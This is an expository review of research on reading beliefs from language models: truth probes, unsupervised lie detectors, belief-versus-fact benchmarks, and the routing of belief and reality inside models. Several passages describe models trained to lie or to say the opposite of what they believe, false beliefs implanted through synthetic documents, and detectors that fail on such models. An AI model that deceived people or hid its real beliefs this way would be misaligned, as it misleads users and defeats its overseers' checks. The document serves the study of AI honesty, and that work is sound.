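In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained the probe on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. It then correctly judged 81 to 83 per cent of statements about general science, a subject not in its training data, depending on which layer of the model it read.

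Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing, though a probe that ignored "not" altogether would have scored a little under 20 per cent. They also trained new probes on the unnegated science statements and on 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy reached only 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences but not in slightly different ones.

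Claims embedded under "Mary believes that" are harder to handle than negated ones. Suppose a tester runs "Mary believes that Al Gore was President on April 20, 2000" through a model and reads the activations at the end. The whole sentence is true, but the claim inside it is false. A truth probe should output "true", but a tester who wants the model's own view about Gore needs the value of the embedded claim. The tester can't work out one value from the other, because "Mary believes that", unlike "not", isn't truth-functional. The tester therefore has to know which of the two the probe is reading.

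### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Failures like this led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

Their accuracy condition requires that what a probe decodes is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" would be no use as a test, because experts disagree about it. The reason for the condition is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start the same way, by assuming that the speaker can tell whether it is raining.

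Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects a model's beliefs, because other features coincide with truth on well-settled claims. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easily verifiable online" and "believed by most Westerners". Because of the second, a perfectly accurate probe might be detecting what the model takes other people to think.

Coherence requires that the decoded values fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a probe that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them. Testers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who is confident that it is even is equally confident that it is not odd.

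Names make this condition harder to apply. Herrmann and Levinstein say that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that a probe extracts. But Frege and Salmon disagree about whether swapping two names for the same person preserves the meaning. A good probe of Lois Lane's brain would presumably give different values for "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong", because she accepts one and rejects the other. A tester who discarded every probe whose values changed when "Clemens" replaced "Twain" might therefore discard a working probe.

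Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. A probe that could read a model's beliefs about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail this condition, and would be useless for finding out what the model believes about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge weak evidence that models do not meet the condition. Work by Marks and Tegmark suggested that the direction of truth differs even between positive and negated statements about cities.

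The last condition, use, is that the model draws on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the claim as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model stores but does not use.

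None of the conditions explicitly requires the state to be the model's own belief. A model helping an expert may keep a record of what the expert thinks, and that record could meet the conditions of accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Only the use condition could rule it out, if the model used the record to predict what the expert would say and not to decide what to recommend.

### Searching for truth without labels

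Labels can only record what people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels to train a probe. They called it contrast-consistent search, and much of the later work on probes is a response to it. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question:

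1. Take a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word.
4. Find the probe p that makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

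L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so Burns and colleagues added the "min" term, which uses the smaller of the two probabilities to penalise indecision. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", then L is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, L is 0.25. The answer to the question comes from averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the first example.

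Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested a model called UnifiedQA by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8, so the method seemed to be detecting what the model knew rather than what it said.

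The formula does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. They also described a way to choose the labelling without those answers in principle.

### How a probe can find Alice's opinion

Truth is far from the only thing that satisfies the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions does so perfectly. Let h(q) be such a feature, for example 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then

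L = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² + min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0 + 0.

The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth. A simple probe may not be able to express every such feature, and the one it finds depends largely on what is most prominent in the activations.

A character's opinions can also satisfy the formula. If Alice thinks that a film review is positive, she does not think that it is negative, so "Alice thinks that" gives opposite values for the two answers, just as truth does. But if she has no view, she believes neither answer, as with Mary and the ski resort, and a probe that tracked this by giving both answers 0 would have an L of 1. The formula therefore cannot distinguish the truth from the opinions of someone who has a view on everything.

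Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They took film reviews, described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or negative. The text ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. Without Alice, the unsupervised probes usually classified reviews correctly as positive or negative. When her opinion was included, they accurately predicted it but failed to predict whether the review itself was positive.

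Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end, rather than track Alice's opinion. In another of their experiments, Alice sorted short texts by topic. In the examples, she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final text did not state her answer, so this experiment avoids the problem. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' formula predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while still doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. Even here, a probe might be tracking which answer the text makes likely rather than what Alice believes.

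Later researchers tried to fix this weakness in the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the answer at the end, but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

Labels can prevent this mistake, because a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would score badly on training examples where she is wrong. But the labels mark what is true, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows as opposed to what people think it knows.

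### Newer probes and false characters

Recent probes do better, but other people's beliefs still affect some of them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They tested earlier probes on the models' true and false answers. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

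Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

They also tested whether probes were following a character's belief. In one example, the prompt tells the model to play a character and states that "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but adds that she may or may not say so. A further test set truth against obedience. A user asks what 7 + 6 is and wants the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank the correct but disobedient "(13)" above the obedient but wrong "[11]". Some of the scores for Llama were:

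| What researchers trained the probe on | Both answers follow the character's prompt | Character privately believes the false answer | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same kind of statements as replies in a chat | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Stories in which a character may have a motive to lie | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
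| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe that tracked Nora's belief would score close to 0 in the third column. None of these did, but the probe trained on plain statements was not much better than guessing. Nora's belief seems to have interfered with what that probe was reading without replacing it. Obedience to instructions was a much bigger problem. The older probes in the table usually ranked the wrong answer higher when it followed the instruction, so a large part of what they measured as truth was probably compliance.

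Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on additional examples in which the prompt told the model to answer falsely, so giving the true answer meant disobeying the prompt. The probe scored at least 0.9 on all three models in the tests with characters. It scored perfectly on the other tests, which they say is not very surprising because they designed its training with those tests in mind. They expect that other misleading features remain.

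Von Klinski and colleagues defined the model's own view much as MASK does, as the answer it gives consistently when it is an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The answer key for the probe therefore came from the model's answers. They also discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. In the remaining questions, the model's view and the truth always agreed, so we cannot tell from the scores which of the two the probe reads. Finding out would require a case like Mary's belief about Gore, in which the model believes a falsehood when it is not playing anyone.

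### One store for belief and reality

A probe only reads a model's activations. To find out what the activations do, researchers have to change them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* to study how a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts.

Steele and colleagues used very simple texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The largest model in their main comparison, Qwen2.5-14B, was right about Anna's belief 98 per cent of the time and about reality 100 per cent. Models of this kind tended to repeat the last colour mentioned, so the researchers varied the order of the two sentences and gave the models a few worked examples in different wording.

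They then looked for a small slice of the model's internal state that controlled the colour in its answer:

1. Run the model on a text for which the right answer is "blue" and record its activations, h.
2. Run it on another text for which the right answer is "red" and record those activations, d.
3. Replace one small slice of h with the same slice of d, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Check whether the answer changes from "blue" to "red".

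If P picks out the part of the activations that lies along a few chosen directions, the altered activations are

h′ = h − Ph + Pd.

A search procedure, which leaves the model unchanged, finds the directions for which the swap most reliably changes the answer. Steele and colleagues then tested the slice on texts not used in the search.

Swapping the slice found for questions about Anna changed answers about reality as well as answers about Anna. If the slice stored her belief as such, swapping it should have changed only the answers about Anna. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random slice and 1 is the effect on the kind of question used in the search, the transfer between belief and reality was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B. The models evidently store a colour in the same way whether Anna believes the cup is that colour or it really is.

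The activations at the colour word also contain information about whose colour it is. In one Qwen model, a probe could be used to distinguish perfectly between words from the sentence about Anna and words from the sentence about reality. But the slice that controlled the colour worked equally well for both sentences. This illustrates why Herrmann and Levinstein require use as well as accuracy, since a probe can pick up information where the model isn't using it for the task.

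The model must still choose between the two colours, and Steele and colleagues found that it does so at the end of the question. They took a slice from a separate text about a different object in a different colour, for example one in which Tom believes the bowl is green. They put the slice into the last word of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The answer became "blue", the colour that Anna believes the cup to be. If the slice had carried a colour, the answer would have become "green", but the slice made the model answer from the believer's point of view. A slice from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief into answers about the facts. Both swaps worked every time, and the colour from the other text never appeared.

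Steele and colleagues call this slice a router, though "selector" is a plainer name. The selectors for belief and reality are separate. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28 per cent of the normal effect.

A swap might work by forcing the model into a state it never normally uses. To check this, Steele and colleagues ran the models normally and removed only the selector. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about Anna fell from 95.6 per cent to zero, and correct answers about reality fell from 100 per cent to 2.2 per cent. The model tended to give the other colour instead. Removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference. The result was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, although that model was less accurate to begin with.

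The selector responds to more than the word "believes". In the one model where Steele and colleagues tested this, a selector trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". The store also holds beliefs that the text does not state. If Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but does not see Ben paint it red, the model has to infer that Carol thinks it is blue. In most of the models, a slice trained on stated beliefs gave considerable control over inferred ones, and vice versa.

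Models use the same arrangement for paintings, films, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) worked mainly with three models of about 3 billion parameters, using sentences such as "If things were different, the cup would be green". A selector trained on one kind of context also controlled the others, with average transfer between 0.71 and 0.89 depending on the model. Belief was no more distinct from hypothetical situations than from other kinds of context.

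Logicians separate belief from these other contexts because swapping two names for the same thing seems able to make a true sentence false after "believes that" but not after "necessarily". Steele and colleagues say that none of their texts made such a swap, so they did not test whether belief reports are opaque for a model. The shared selector therefore does not show that models ignore this difference.

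They found that a model can report from one slice of its internal state and reason from another. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. Swapping one slice always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Swapping a different slice always changed who received it, and changed the reported colour in 32 per cent of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the reporting slice also changed the recipient 49 per cent of the time. A researcher who finds a state that controls what a model says about a claim should therefore check separately whether the model reasons from that state.

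Decoding a value from a model's activations does not show whose view it is. "Blue" in the store could be the cup's actual colour, the colour Anna believes it to be, or its colour in a painting. To tell which, one also has to find the selector. The same may be true of truth probes, but the experiments concern colours, not truth values, and do not show that truth probes read from the same store.

The experiments also have limits. The models in the main paper had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and the texts used a handful of templates and colours. In the Qwen models, inserting the selector for belief into a question that was already about belief sometimes disrupted the answer, although it should have had no effect. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the artificial texts that supplied the slice.

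A more basic limit is that "reality" in these texts is whatever the narrator states. The cup is fictional, and the model had no view about its colour before reading the sentence. The selector for reality may therefore pick out what the narrator states rather than what the model believes. One could test this with a text that includes "Anna believes that Paris is in Italy" and does not correct her. The model would then have to answer the question about reality from what it learned in training. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found is a belief.

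### Facts that researchers implant by training

To test a probe on a model's own beliefs, a researcher has to know what the model believes, preferably including something false. One way to know this is to train the belief into the model. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues had a language model write many documents that assumed a false claim was true, then trained a model on them. They checked whether the trained model applied the claim to related questions, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the same way as things it already knew. Plausible falsehoods often passed these tests. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from the model's genuine knowledge.

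This supplies the case missing from von Klinski and colleagues' test. If a probe gives an implanted falsehood the same value as an ordinary fact, it is measuring something other than simply whether the statement is true. Training on false documents can change what it measures, as one would expect of a belief.

Llama adopted the claims when Slocum and colleagues trained it on the documents, even though the original model had rated the documents on many subjects as very likely written by a language model. The trained models also rated documents about the false claim they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had.

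Putting a false claim in the prompt has a weaker effect than training a model on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to treat whatever appears in a specially marked part of its prompt as fact. For each claim used in this training, a language model wrote between 200 and 500 documents that assumed the claim was true. This worked better than stating the claim to a model without the training, but the trained model gave way when a user argued with it over several turns. For comparison, the researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, and these held to their claims more firmly.

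However, an implanted belief is an imperfect answer key. The trainers know which belief they intended, but the model may only have learned to talk as if it had that belief. Smith and colleagues argue that this makes it about as hard to establish what a specially trained model believes as what any other model believes.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to deal with this by training 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, then looking for the hidden belief in their written reasoning and behaviour on new tasks. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, most existing models trained for such tests did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said.

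Cooney and colleagues then compared four lie detectors. In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when the prompt told the model to lie. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector that used activations or the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only the detector that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent across lies and honest answers. It did well partly because the researchers had checked the models' hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning, which favours beliefs that are visible there. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

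## Experiments on whether models separate a claim from someone's belief in it

If a model treated "Do you believe that p?" as another way of asking whether p is true, this would be hard to detect from its answers. A sincere speaker who knows her own mind also answers that question by considering p, so she and the model would usually give the same answers. Questions about other people are a better test, because a person can believe something false or have no view about something true. Using a model's answers to questions about whether someone believes that p as evidence requires knowing whether the model can distinguish the claim from the belief.

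### An early test of substitution

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, started with a theorem about languages. They call a language strongly transparent if every expression in it has the same meaning wherever it occurs. They assume that a language is compositional, which means that the meanings of a sentence's parts fix the meaning of the whole. The theorem is that a compositional language with opaque contexts cannot be strongly transparent. In outline:

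1. Suppose that every expression keeps its meaning in every context.
2. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" mean the same on their own, since they name the same man. By step 1, they also mean the same after "Lois Lane believes".
3. The other words in "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" keep their meanings too when "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman".
4. The parts therefore have the same meanings in both sentences, so the two sentences mean the same.
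5. But one of them can be true while the other is false, so they do not mean the same, and the supposition in step 1 is wrong.

Frege would have welcomed the conclusion, since he held that names refer to something different after "believes that". Salmon would reject step 5, because on his view the two sentences cannot differ in truth value. The theorem derives its conclusion from the assumption that belief reports are opaque, and it cannot prove that assumption.

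Whether English is strongly transparent matters for language models because of a 2021 proof. It showed that a learner can in principle work out which expressions of a strongly transparent language mean the same thing, just by seeing statements that one expression equals another. The proof does not apply to English if English is not strongly transparent.

Wu and colleagues first tried an invented language made up of "and", "or", "not" and symbols for true and false. They trained a small model, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on lines stating that one formula equals another. A probe on its activations could identify with 98.8 per cent accuracy whether two new formulas had the same truth value. They then changed the meaning of "not" so that it could also reverse the value of symbols elsewhere in the formula. Accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent, so the model learned less when meaning depended on context,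 though still a good deal.

The English experiments used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description of the same thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, since she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. Probes on GPT-2-XL and Google's BERT-large perfectly distinguished equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones, but they could have done so by relying on the verb "wants".

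The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording in only one half. The verbs no longer indicated the answer, and accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51 per cent for BERT-large. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

This is weak evidence even about those two models, because a simple probe can miss information that a model has, and nobody asked the models any questions. Wu and colleagues also expect untrained people to call the Gagarin sentences equivalent. On a *de re* reading those people would be right, because anyone who wants to meet Gagarin wants to meet someone who was in fact the first person in space.

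A similar test on recent, capable models is hard to find, though it would not be difficult to run. A tester could invent a woman with two names, tell a story in which Mary knows her by only one of them, and ask about Mary's beliefs using each name. The Superman example would be a poor choice because models have been trained on philosophers' discussions of it and could repeat the accepted answer.

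### False beliefs that models will not confirm

There is much more evidence on a simpler question, which involves no second name. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a benchmark called KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Evaluation". It applies 13 tasks to each of 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, which makes 13,000 questions. The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". Some of the tasks are:

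| Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Depends on whether p is true |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Depends on whether p is true |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes |
| A statement that James believes p and Mary does not, followed by a question about whether James believes it | Yes |

In the third task, GPT-4o confirmed the user's belief 98.2 per cent of the time when p was true but only 64.4 per cent of the time when p was false. Across all the models in the 2024 study, the averages were 92.1 and 54.4 per cent. The models did much better when somebody else held the false belief, confirming it 80.7 per cent of the time.

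*Nature Machine Intelligence* published an expanded version in November 2025, covering 24 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and that older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. When the belief was someone else's, the drop in accuracy was 15.5 per cent for the older models and 1.6 per cent for the newer ones.

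The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's beliefs, but they had nearly as much trouble with the user's beliefs as the older models did. This difference is hard to explain as a failure to understand "believe", since both tasks use the same verb.

The models corrected users when they should have acknowledged the users' beliefs, but some press coverage reported the opposite. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", although the press release reproduced on the same page explains the finding correctly. James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a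 myth instead of acknowledging his belief.

"Yes" is arguably not always the right answer. "I believe that p" is only evidence that the user believes p, since the user may be joking or testing the model, and it would be reasonable to suspect this more often when p is absurd. The problem does not arise for Mary, because the prompt stipulates what she believes. This might explain part of the difference between the two tasks, but GPT-4o failed to confirm more than a third of the users' false beliefs, which seems too many for suspicion alone to explain.

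A more serious weakness in the scoring is that the correct answer to every belief-confirmation task is "yes", so a system that always said "yes" would get full marks. The high scores for Mary are therefore only modest evidence that the newer models understand belief reports. The low scores for the user are more informative, because something must have led the models away from an answer they could have copied from the prompt.

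### Answering a different question

To find the cause, Nguyen and Salim gave the user task to ten open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The gap between true and false claims was largest for "I vaguely remember", at 50 percentage points.

When users said they were 0 to 80 per cent confident in a claim, the five largest models were right at least 73 per cent of the time, whether the claim was true or false. When users said they were 100 per cent confident, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims barely changed. The models were apparently most likely to correct a false claim when the user was certain of it.

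"I seriously doubt" was the expression that reversed the gap, possibly because the models judged whether the doubt was justified instead of whether the user had expressed it. A model doing this would wrongly answer "no" when the claim was true and correctly answer "yes" when it was false, so it would do better on false claims, as these models did.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were checking facts. Nguyen and Salim had another language model sort samples of it by strategy, and 42.9 per cent consisted mainly of checking the claim. On false claims, the models gave the right answer in 25.1 per cent of those cases and in 75.8 per cent of the rest. A correlation like this might arise because some prompts both invite fact-checking and are hard for other reasons. So the researchers added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking, and measured accuracy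 on false claims again:

| What the user says | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Telling models not to check facts improved their results by more than 32 points for the ordinary belief verbs. The instruction contains no information about what the user believes, so it should not have helped if the models could not separate that belief from the truth. The improvement suggests that they could, but were answering the wrong question, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion.

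The mistake is understandable. Someone who has just said "I believe that p" already knows the answer to "Do I believe that p?", so a listener who wants to be helpful may take the question to mean "Am I right to believe that p?" The models handle "Does Mary believe that p?" better, perhaps because it sounds more like an ordinary comprehension question.

Because "yes" is always correct here, the instruction could also have worked by making the models more agreeable. The main experiment does not rule this out, but a smaller one makes it less likely for Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and Salim weakened the model's attention to the claim, which is how much it draws on those words while producing its answer. The model then correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief in 71 per cent of cases, up from 59. When asked whether the claim itself was true, where the right answer was "no", its accuracy fell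 only from 83 to 80 per cent. It would have fallen much more if the model had merely become more inclined to say "yes". In the other nine models, the effect of weakening attention was small, mixed or absent.

The models still failed to confirm about a fifth of false beliefs after being told not to check facts, so confusion about the task may not fully explain their errors, at least for models of this size.

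### What an answer about the user reveals about the model

A model that confuses the two questions gives away something about p when it answers a question about the user. KaBLE has 500 true and 500 false statements, so GPT-4o's percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

| GPT-4o's answer to "Do I believe that p?" | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the belief | 491 | 322 |
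| Does not confirm it | 9 | 178 |

Now suppose that someone sees only GPT-4o's answer and does not know whether p is true. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between how often the answer occurs when p is false and how often it occurs when p is true. For a refusal to confirm, this is

Pr(refusal | p is false) / Pr(refusal | p is true) = 0.356 / 0.018 ≈ 20.

A refusal is therefore about 20 times as likely when p is false as when it is true, while a confirmation is only about 1.5 times as likely when p is true as when it is false (0.982 / 0.644). If the observer initially thinks p is equally likely to be true or false, a refusal raises the probability that it is false to 95 per cent, while a confirmation raises the probability that it is true to only 60 per cent.

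Nothing in the prompt indicates whether p is true, so that information has to come from GPT-4o. The obvious explanation is that the model has a view about p and its answer about the user reveals that view. If its answers depended only on what the user believed, they would reveal nothing about the model's view, and both ratios would be 1.

The inference depends on several assumptions. The most important is that GPT-4o's view of p usually agrees with the truth, because the calculation compares true claims with false ones, not claims the model accepts with claims it rejects. The difference is probably small for the clear-cut statements in KaBLE, but a better test would include claims the model gets wrong. If GPT-4o refused to confirm a true belief because it took the belief to be false, the refusal would depend on the model's own view. The false statements might also share some quirk of wording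 that prompts a refusal, whether or not the model has any view about them.

The equal numbers of true and false claims also matter. In most conversations, people say more true things than false ones. If only one claim in ten were false, a refusal would raise the probability that the claim is false to 69 per cent instead of 95. The figure of 20 is also sensitive to small changes because it rests on nine refusals of true beliefs. With 15, it would have been 12.

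How much a model's answer reveals about p also depends on the wording. When the user said "I seriously doubt that p", the ten models in Nguyen and Salim's study failed to confirm the doubt 45.6 per cent of the time if p was true and 30.9 per cent if it was false. Failure to confirm was therefore about 1.5 times as likely when p was true. After the instruction not to check facts, the ratio was only 1.1, so an observer would learn almost nothing about p.

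### "Thinks" as a hint that someone is wrong

When the belief is somebody else's, models sometimes err in the opposite direction. Psychologists have long used the false-belief test to study how children understand belief. In the test, a character puts a book in a box, and a second character then moves it to a basket. The first character should still expect to find the book in the box if she was out of the room, but in the basket if she saw the move.

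Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages of this kind to 41 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence, and they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably took account of whether the character had seen the move. The models were right 56.4 per cent of the time on average and the best 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Larger models generally did better.

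Half of the passages ended with words such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the other half with words such as "John looks for the book in the". The correct location was the same for both endings, but "thinks" shifted the models' answers, on average, towards the place where the book no longer was, and so towards attributing a false belief to John. People showed the same tendency, at a strength almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

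Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" weakly implies that John is wrong, because a speaker who knew he was right could have used "knows". A model could learn this from text, where writers often use "thinks" for beliefs they doubt or reject.

In that case "thinks" should help a model when the character is wrong and mislead it when the character is right. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 17 open-weight models on the same passages. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move but worse when she had seen it. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", while further training in reasoning increased it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also followed the OLMo 2 family of models through training and found that the effect appeared during the initial training on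 text.

In both kinds of error, the truth of the claim affects an answer that should depend only on what the person believes. A model that will not confirm the user's false belief is treating "I believe that" a little like the one-input truth function that keeps the value of p. A model that takes "John thinks" as a sign that John is wrong is treating it a little like the function that reverses the value. Neither comparison is exact, since GPT-4o still confirmed most false beliefs and the best models in the other study usually placed the book correctly.

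Despite the low scores on these passages, not all models of the period failed such tests. The models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* made no errors on the standard version. But other researchers had found that ChatGPT could go wrong after small changes, such as making the container transparent so that the character could see inside. A perfect score may therefore reflect familiarity with a famous test.

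Newer models also do well on a task that is less like the textbook examples. Nearly all of the 12 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted that a speaker might assert a falsehood she believed, even against her own evidence.

### Training on claims that someone else makes

A model may also need to separate claims from beliefs during training. Its training text contains huge numbers of claims that the writer only reports, as in "Many people believe that we use 10 per cent of our brains". If the model learned these claims but not the words around them, it could come to believe whatever its sources attribute to others.

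A direct test would use three copies of one model. The first trains on documents that assert p, the second on documents that call p false, and the third on documents that report Mary's belief in p. The tester asks each copy whether p is true and whether Mary believes it. Only the first copy should have learned p, although the third might reasonably become a little more confident in p if Mary is usually right.

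Several studies address this question indirectly. In one experiment, *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on text containing conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, along with descriptions that had no source attached. The unsourced descriptions matched TechNews in 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the experiment, and BusinessNews in the rest. The models learned to answer as the more reliable source would, so they had kept track of which source said what rather than simply absorbing every description as fact.

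*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on the same falsehood. It uses 12 facts on which the original model strongly preferred the true version. One set of training data instructed the model to answer as if the false version were true and never to admit that it was false. Another described a world in which the false version had happened and what followed from it, and told the model that it knew this version to be true. Both kinds of training made the models misaligned, meaning that they began to behave in ways their developers would not want, but to different degrees. The models had evidently learned more than the false answer, because the side effects depended on how the data presented the falsehood. The result does not show which kind of training, if either, changed what the models believed.

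A warning given after training seems to have little effect. *Believe It or Not* implanted a false claim in Llama 3.3 70B, then told the model that its training had just included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. Its acceptance of the claim fell only slightly. But a model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and still identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether a model treats a claim as true can therefore depend on the task, even when it was deliberately trained on that claim.

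The effects of training a model on someone else's point of view can also spread beyond that person. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to react as an ordinary person would in a conversation with a counsellor. Some training reactions came from people who believed they were worthless, and others from people who believed they had worth. The models chose the belief behind their training reactions more often than chance in every other setting the researchers tried.

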